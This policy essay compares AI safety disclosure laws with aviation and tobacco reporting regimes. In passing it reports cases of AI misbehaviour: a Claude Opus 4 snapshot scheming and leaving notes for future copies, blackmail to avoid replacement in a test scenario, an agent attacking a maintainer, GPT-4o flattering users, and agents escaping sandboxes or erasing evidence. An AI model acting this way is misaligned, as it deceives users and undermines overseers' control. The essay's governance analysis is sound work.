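# How mandatory safety disclosure laws affect who first reports AI misbehaviour

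## Who reported AI misbehaviour before the law required it

AI developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and they sometimes catch a model misbehaving, such as by lying to a user or bypassing a security control. Until 2025, it was mostly up to the developer whether to disclose this. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most capable models to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to authorities. To tell whether these rules have changed anything, we need to know how misbehaviour became public without them.

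### What counts as misbehaviour, and how it comes to light

Misbehaviour here means that a model deceives people, evades controls or acts beyond its task. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (those trained with very large computing power), scores incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the model knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Deception is what the model did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence (METR, 2026). Researchers usually call it scheming when a model pursues a goal its developer or user does not share and hides that it is doing so.

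METR's catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Some of the best-known disclosures come from such tests, so they belong in this account too, but they are a different kind of evidence. A lie that researchers elicit in a fictional office shows that a model can be led to lie, but not that it does so during someone's real work.

Developers' own public documents were the source of 24 of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, more than any other source. Of those, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are documents published with a model to report its tests and known failures, and three came from one OpenAI blog post. These counts mostly reflect which companies publish enough detail for METR to score an incident, rather than how often their models misbehave. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

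Outside researchers supplied another 18 of the 44, all from METR's own evaluations. This route depends partly on the developer's goodwill. For the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies could drop out silently before approving the use of their non-public information, and could redact what they had shared. METR also says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. The companies' terms were still an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for approval.

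Sometimes the target of AI misbehaviour reports it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that offered a code change to matplotlib, a software library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Because the attack was public, finding it did not require a monitoring system.

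Users also reported AI misbehaviour by posting what they saw. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that people had shared on X, and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. They chose X partly because a widely noticed failure of the coding company Replit's AI agent had surfaced there first and forced Replit to update the agent. Public incident databases rely heavily on news stories, so they tend to miss technical failures that cause no serious harm. User posts capture some of these failures, but only those that users can see in models available to the public.

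There is no good figure for how much AI misbehaviour developers miss on their own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers production incidents of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a reporting system built entirely on developers' monitoring would miss many incidents.

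The last route, a private report to an authority, barely existed for AI before the new laws. The closest examples in METR's catalogue are two incidents that companies shared with METR on condition of anonymity, but METR has no regulatory powers.

### Three things "first" can mean

"First reported" can refer to three different events: detection, when someone notices the behaviour; notification, when someone privately tells a party who did not know; and publication, when someone makes it public. Different people can do each of these, months apart.

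Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed more readily than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-propagating worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo reported this to Anthropic and advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Although Apollo discovered the behaviour, the public learned of it from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which quotes Apollo's summary at length.

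Anthropic was the first to publish the behaviour, and Apollo was the first to report it privately. It is less clear who detected it first, because Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely mirrored what its own staff had already seen. Anthropic also controlled how the findings were presented. It wrote in the card that Apollo had told the model in most of its tests to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that the snapshot had a fault, since largely fixed, which made it too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic believed the released model behaved about as well as other deployed models, but it had not rerun Apollo's tests on that model, so readers had to take its word.

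The distinction matters because a law can affect each event separately. A duty to report incidents to an authority governs notification, while a duty to publish safety documents governs publication. Neither directly makes anyone notice misbehaviour, but both can give companies a reason to look harder for it or to avoid looking.

### What companies had promised

In 2023, before the disclosure laws, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) included publishing reports on all significant new models, with safety evaluations and limitations; working towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies; and rewarding outsiders who found flaws. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

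At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Several already had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They said they should still share the fuller detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The plan to tell officials more than the public was therefore written down before any of the new laws took effect.

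Neither text set a deadline for reporting an incident or named an office to receive the report, and nobody checked compliance with the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. These scores probably understate what companies did, since a company got no credit for keeping a promise without publicising it, but such compliance does little for public disclosure.

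Disclosure was not improving on its own either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, from training data to use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changed criteria and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But most companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 also dropped, including Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14.

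Companies were also inconsistent about publishing system cards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a full card, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both recently been criticised for publishing cards late or not at all. Safety frameworks did spread. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. But a framework describes what a company plans to do, and a company can publish a good one without disclosing any incidents.

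### Two cases from spring 2025

Both of these cases are history. They concern models that their developers have since replaced, and they serve here only as a baseline.

In the first case, the developer published before anyone else. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept replacement. When gentler options were available, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers,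 the model strongly preferred them.

The engineer was fictional, so no victim could have come forward. Without the system card, the public would probably have had to wait for an outside researcher to think of a similar test. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these blackmail scenarios. They later found different failures in newer models from several companies.

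The opposite happened in the second case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This misbehaviour was milder, with no escape or hidden plan, but it went against OpenAI's published rules for its models. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model praising almost any idea, including outright delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

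Four days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had missed the problem. Some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). The company had no pre-launch test for it, and trials with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns. Arguably, OpenAI's testers partly detected the fault, and users were the first to identify it and report it publicly.

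OpenAI also had no obvious place to publish the testers' doubts. It wrote system cards for big launches, and it considered this update fairly subtle and didn't think it needed announcing. Because voluntary disclosure was tied to major releases, it did not cover faults that arrived between them.

### What a legal duty might change

The most hopeful expectation is that companies will disclose more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a system for reporting adverse events narrows the gap between what industry knows and what government knows. There is some evidence that companies reveal more when asked. In 2024 the transparency index began requiring companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators.

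If the laws work this way, safety documents written after they took effect should contain failures and test details that the same company used to leave out. Companies that published little should start publishing, and developers should more often be the first to report their own incidents. It would count against the idea if outsiders kept reporting incidents first, or if the documents contained nothing that the better voluntary ones lacked. A rise in disclosed incidents would prove little, because developers could be disclosing more only because more incidents were happening. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents in users' posts grew 4.9-fold over their six-month window.

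A legal duty could instead make disclosure formulaic. The transparency index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid a low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one. If a law listed required topics, such companies could aim only to cover those. Signs of this would be passages repeated from one model's report to the next, headings that follow the law's wording, and assurances in place of the results companies used to publish. It would be evidence against this if a company published an embarrassing finding about a specific model that the law didn't require it to disclose.

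Uniformity should count as a bad sign only if specific information disappears as the format becomes standard. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, recommends fixed categories over narrative text because they protect privacy. Standard forms also make incidents easier to compare.

The remaining possibility is that discoveries move into confidential reports, so officials would learn more while the public learned less. There are good reasons for confidentiality. The California report describes a US aviation scheme that keeps reports confidential to encourage people to file them, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to under-report. Strong evidence of this shift would be an incident that a regulator knew about well before the public did, especially if the public then heard of it from a journalist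 or a victim, or a system card that omitted the kind of failure the same developer used to publish. Prompt publication alongside the private report would be evidence against the shift.

A large number of confidential reports would not be enough to show that reporting had moved out of public view, because some may describe events that companies would previously have told nobody about. Officials would then have gained information without the public losing any. Some events may also fall outside the duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues observe that legal definitions of a reportable incident tend to be narrower than the ones researchers use. If a law's definition excludes most of what goes wrong, the law could have almost no effect on disclosure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving regulatory credit to firms that disclose near misses, which are events that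 show a safety failure but cause little or no harm.

Confidential reporting is also the hardest of these effects to check, because reports kept private leave no public evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a usable test by assessing governments partly on whether they have published official records of specific AI incidents they received or handled since 2024. Where such records exist, anyone can compare them with what the developer told the public and when.

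## What earlier mandatory reporting rules did to disclosure in other industries

By 2025, lawmakers drafting AI rules could draw on decades of safety reporting in other industries. Aviation offers some of the best evidence, because US officials collected reports of similar events under several different rules. One scheme produced far more information than its designers had planned for, while another left many reports out of the published figures. Health warnings on cigarette packs are a clear precedent for formulaic disclosure.

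The largest aviation reporting scheme is voluntary, so it is better evidence of what makes people willing to report than of what happens when a law forces them to.

### Why pilots began reporting their own mistakes

A near miss between two aircraft leaves no wreckage to investigate, so the regulator usually depends on someone involved to report it. In the 1960s, many people didn't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, told pilots in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) that it attributed this to fear of punishment. From January 1968, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also withhold the report from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

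Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the FAA revoked this immunity after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically, and that the agency abandoned the scheme. The timing is doubtful, since an FAA notice extended the immunity to the end of 1971. Eisenbraun also relied on congressional testimony from aviation groups that were defending immunity in a later scheme. The fall in reports is plausible, but Eisenbraun's account is weak evidence of how much the immunity mattered.

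A crash in December 1974 showed the danger of poor reporting. TWA flight 514 hit a ridge in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to descend. A similar clearance had already confused United Airlines crews. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared its incident only within the company, but *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says United told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information. In both accounts, people had noticed the hazard before the crash, but the warning did not help prevent it.

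In 1975 the FAA tried collecting safety reports itself and, according to AOPA, received none in six months. Pilots and controllers did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them. Many also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from the earlier near-miss study. In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, which had no power to discipline anyone. Billings, who managed the project at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. Eisenbraun gives the increase as about tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with AOPA's figure of zero, but reporting clearly rose.

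Anyone working in aviation can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. Reporters who violated a rule avoid a fine or licence suspension if they file within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still formally find that a violation took place.

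By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them in that year. The designers had expected about 2,000 a year. AOPA says about 7% of the reports reach the public online database, with airports disguised as "ZZZ". NASA also sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, but it can't order anyone to act. In the first quarter it issued 130 alerts and received responses to 108, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

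The reports were valuable mainly because they described human error, which accident investigators can often only guess at. About 70% of the early reports described such errors. One pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night reported that controllers had assigned him an altitude of 3,500 feet and steered him into an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of this kind, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning.

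NASA's aviation reporting scheme is good evidence that reporting schemes can bring out information people would otherwise keep to themselves. It also shows that confidentiality can be compatible with fuller disclosure. NASA keeps reporters' identities secret but publishes a selection of their detailed accounts, and the public probably knows more about aviation mistakes than it would if every report carried a name.

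### How much protection reporters needed

Under the original immunity, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed anything. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity while keeping reporters anonymous, complaining that it was blocking enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

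Pilots' and controllers' groups replied that people would stop reporting. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, also disputed the claim of damage. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time, and another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures.

The two sides compromised. Since 1979, only a person who files a report gets protection, and the FAA continues its investigation regardless. Eisenbraun worried that this would discourage some reporters or distort the data. In the long run, reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023. The scheme evidently did not need blanket immunity to survive, though the increase shouldn't be credited to the narrower immunity, because air traffic has grown and filing online is easier than posting a form.

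Fear of punishment explains only some reports. According to AOPA, about 42% have nothing to do with an infraction, so the people who file them have no penalty to avoid. They presumably file because they fly in the same airspace and want the hazard fixed.

### Reports the regulator had but did not count

The FAA also kept its own count of near midair collisions, separate from NASA's scheme. In 1981 the government fired three-quarters of the FAA's air traffic controllers for striking. Over the next few years, the agency often cited a fall in near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before.

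The FAA's database undercounted near misses. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for the US Congress, describes how a consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from FAA field offices. The group sampled three of the agency's nine regions and found a significant number of near misses that had never entered the database. The FAA later acknowledged that near misses had been rising steadily since the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike.

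The FAA revised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983, and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The original counts had missed about two in five reports in 1983 and about half in 1984. Staff entered a report in the database only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and some never reached headquarters. From January 1985, the FAA required staff to log every report on receipt and investigate it within 90 days.

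This case only partly supports the worry that AI discoveries will move into confidential reports. Pilots had not been publishing their near misses before, so the scheme took no information away from the public. The case does show that a regulator can hold reports that contradict its own public claims, and that an outsider may need the raw records to find out. Moore does not establish that anyone hid the reports deliberately, and a badly designed procedure would be enough to explain the contradiction.

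Even complete counts can be hard to interpret. Moore notes that safety specialists did not consider near-miss totals a good measure of danger, because they depend on pilots' subjective judgement and usually mix near-catastrophes with minor encounters. Decades later, a change in the reporting rules made it hard to tell whether flying had become more dangerous. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* says that reported failures to keep aircraft properly separated rose from 1,895 in the year to September 2011 to 4,394 in the following year. The FAA attributed the rise to its introduction of reporting without fear of punishment, and of automated reporting at some facilities. Two government watchdogs were not fully convinced, because error rates had also risen at centres that already used computerised reporting.

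### When companies can comply without revealing much

From 1966, US cigarette packs had to carry a warning that "smoking may be hazardous to your health". By then, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm. The companies lobbied for a single line in place of a stronger warning, and opposed a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on packs. A company could comply fully by printing the same sentence as its competitors, without disclosing its research.

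Much of what the tobacco companies knew came out decades later through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The label did not cause the secrecy, because the companies had been casting doubt on the science since the 1950s. The problem was how little the rule required. The California Report says explicitly that it does not attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies.

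*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why mandatory disclosure often disappoints. It cites a study of 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. Other research it cites found that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information these rules produce. The review appeared after the first AI safety disclosure laws, but lawmakers could have consulted the older research it draws on.

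Shen and colleagues apply this to AI training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data behind their generative AI systems, including whether it contains personal information. A developer can meet that last requirement with a "yes", but readers learn very little from that answer because they still can't tell whether their own data is included. Outsiders also struggle to check the answer by examining the finished model, since a model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it.

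Safety documents for AI models have an advantage over consumer labels because their main readers are researchers, journalists and other companies, who will work through a long technical document and notice when a test result has gone missing. So research on whether ordinary consumers read disclosures probably overstates the problem for AI safety documents. But expert readers find a company's claims just as hard to check as consumers do.

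### What seems to decide the result

Much of the difference between these cases seems to come from what triggers a report, what protection from penalty is offered, how much detail is required, and what gets published. The California Report uses a similar list for designing a reporting system, but it treats who reports as a separate choice and discusses protection mainly as an incentive.

The FAA set broad criteria for reporting near misses in aviation. It accepted a report if a pilot believed a near miss had happened, no matter how far apart the aircraft were. It then sorted the reports by severity, classing those with less than 100 feet of separation as critical. For AI, the California Report instead recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, which officials could expand after reviewing the first reports. It argued that overly inclusive criteria had sometimes overwhelmed other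 agencies with uninformative reports.

That is a reasonable concern for an agency with few staff, but a law that requires reports only after harm loses much of what made aviation reporting valuable. A pilot who reports a close call warns others before anyone gets hurt. Under such a law, the warning comes too late, or the company has no duty to give it.

The California Report, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warns that many companies may conclude a law doesn't cover them if they are left to decide. A rule that requires incident reports has the same weakness if only the developer has seen the incident.

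A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. The California Report cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It concludes that reporting works better when reporters share the regulator's interest in fixing the problem, or when the law protects them from penalties (a "safe harbour"). It adds that companies need to be equipped to detect the events.

The cigarette warning and the NASA scheme differ most in how much detail they provide. In 1979, NASA's analysts tried to phone back about 16% of the people who filed reports to ask what the form had missed. Officials who only receive a form are more likely to get the minimum detail.

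The California Report generally favoured making safety practices public, partly because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from technology. But it accepted confidentiality for incident reports to protect companies' proprietary information, and suggested that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers. It also supported voluntary reporting by users alongside mandatory reporting by developers.

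One of its suggestions was that developers might be exempted from mandatory incident reports if they did enough testing before release and published a summary. The exemption would reward good system cards, but it could have reduced reporting, and incident reports are most useful for problems that testing misses, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

California's legislature adopted some of this advice in SB 53, the bill that became the state's AI safety law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, traces the bill's combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public to the California Report. It also lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. These limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, consistent with the report's advice to start with a narrow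 trigger. They also moved risk assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries for the state.

### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The aviation scheme's anonymity doesn't transfer well to AI. NASA can hide one pilot among the roughly 100,000 reports it receives each year. That figure comes from an official notice cited in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so if a state published a detailed account of an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, readers could often guess the developer. Officials would have to choose between identifying the company and publishing something too vague to learn from. They would also have too few reports to spot the trends that NASA looks for.

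The reporters are different too. Pilots file as individuals, and the waiver removes the penalty they fear most. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue but caps civil penalties at $1 million. Such a company probably worries more about lawsuits and losing customers or investors, which a waiver of state penalties would not prevent. An employee or outside evaluator who could lose a job or contract by raising a problem is more like the pilot.

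Aviation incidents also tend to have witnesses. Bond told Congress that an observer or third party had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. A pilot who breaks a rule in view of a controller has good reason to file a report before the FAA investigates. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, there may be no outside witness, so the developer risks less by staying silent. The incentive to report is stronger when an AI agent gets into another organisation's systems, because that organisation might notice and go public first.

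The lesson from the FAA's faulty count applies more directly to AI, since any agency can lose, delay or misclassify reports. In the FAA's case, a consumer group could demand the original reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and instead provides for anonymised, aggregated annual summaries from January 2027. If a summary left out half the incidents, outsiders could not use a records request to find the missing ones.

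## The EU Code of Practice: reports written mainly for the regulator

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, and much of their other safety documentation is confidential in the European Union. Developers send the full versions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and in some cases they don't have to publish anything.

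### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market or society. The law presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model well before the public does.

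Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It does not specify a number of days for that report, and none of these duties involves telling the public.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, even if a later version has a new name. Some models released in 2026 could therefore still be in the grace period, and the Commission accepts that identifying them may require non-public technical details.

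### The Code and its signatories

Most of the practical detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. A developer can sign and follow it to show compliance with the Act, or argue to the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A developer that refuses to sign still has the duties in Article 55, and signing is not conclusive evidence of meeting them.

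OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers Article 55. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission said in a 2026 statement that "most of the relevant providers" had signed, but it did not name them, so this list may be out of date.

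### The framework and the Model Report

Under the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory first writes a safety framework. The framework defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and sets out which risks the company would accept and what safeguards each tier would need. The company also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

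Signatories review their framework at least once a year, and the review must cover any occasions when they failed to follow it. Outsiders would find those admissions useful, but Measure 1.4 of the Code only commits companies to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, and does not mention the review.

The second document, the Model Report, covers a specific model. In it, the company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The company also includes all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

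The samples could help the AI Office check a company's claims against examples of what its model did in testing. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. By contrast, when Anthropic published Apollo Research's criticism of an early version of Claude Opus 4, readers had to take the company's word that the released model behaved better. Signatories must also attach available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

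Companies should give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Companies do not have to wait for the Office's approval, so the public may start using the model before officials receive the evaluation results.

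Companies must update the report if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A serious incident or further training that changes how the model behaves could do this. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

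These rules partly close the gap in disclosure for updates between major releases, such as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. They would have applied to that update only if it materially weakened the case that GPT-4o's systemic risks were acceptable.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission considers that Article 55 also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Measure 9.3 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines:

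| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

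Signatories must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model played a part, even indirectly. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that notices late can report late. To limit this, signatories agree to look for incidents in places such as police reports, the news, social media and research papers. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the AI Office. This is a sensible addition because users and outside researchers were often the ones who noticed misbehaviour before the law.

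On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes its fields as matching the Code's list of required information. The initial report covers:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- what material exists on the model's role
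- what the company has done or plans to do
- anything it recommends that the authorities do

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A regulator learns far more from these reports than from a single form, though the account still comes from the company.

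The Code gives companies that report little protection. Signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing but, unlike the US aviation scheme for pilots, the Code doesn't promise to spare them a fine. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the principle to the EU's rules on reporting data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

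### What the public gets

Under Measure 10.2, the Code's main commitment to public transparency on safety, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to include the sample transcripts or individual test results.

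A company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed. If all its models qualify, it can also skip the summary of its framework. The company first judges for itself whether a model qualifies and whether publication is "necessary", but it must justify to the AI Office any claim that a model is similarly safe.

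Measure 10.2 does not mention serious incident reports. A signatory could report a breach to the AI Office within five days, send every update on time and never tell the public, all without breaking the Code. The Code also does not provide for annual summaries like those planned in California, so it gives outsiders no way to learn how many reports the Office has received.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive, particularly trade secrets, other confidential business information and intellectual property. The Code applies this article to everything that companies send the AI Office under the Safety and Security chapter. The article restricts only the recipients, so a company can still publish its own incident report, and can even deliver its Model Report as a public link. Article 78 is therefore not a good reason for a company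 to publish less than it used to.

One part of the Code could help outsiders publish first. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure, but the procedure cannot block publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. This is an improvement, since METR had once needed companies' approval for certain evaluation reports. However, the access provision covers only models already on the market, and much of the misbehaviour in 2026 happened in companies' own tests.

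### Whether the Act covers models that stay in the lab

The Act regulates general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. Developers often use a model internally long before that, and may never release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. If the Act doesn't cover models while they are only used internally, developers have no duty under it to report what those models do.

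The narrow reading relies on three passages in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, Article 55 does not require a report when an agent breaks out of a pre-release test, though the breakout may violate other laws.

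Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, examines both sides and sets out a detailed case for a broader reading. It has three steps:

1. Under the Act, a company "puts into service" an AI system if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. An AI system is roughly a model plus the software that lets people use it or lets it act.
2. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
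3. A developer that gives its staff an agent built on an unreleased model has therefore already placed the model on the market.

Pistillo adds that, under the narrow reading, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems while exempting those built on its most capable models, which would be a strange result.

The second step is probably the weakest. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, so the argument relies on the preamble's recitals to extend the article's scope. Pistillo accepts in the same paper that recitals can help interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. The words "in the EU" are also a problem if all the staff using the agent are in San Francisco, though Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if people in the EU use the agent's output.

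The Act's research exemption could cover much of what developers do with unreleased models. Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow because the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and using a model to build the next commercial one seems product-oriented. Pistillo cites the EU's chemicals law in support, which defines scientific research partly as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The idea of controlled conditions is useful for AI research, but the one-tonne limit has no obvious equivalent there.

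The European Commission treats a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market in at least two cases: when the company needs it to offer a product or service to others in the EU, and when using the model affects the rights of people there. An agent that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might qualify, but a prototype that staff only test probably wouldn't. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines behind this view are not binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

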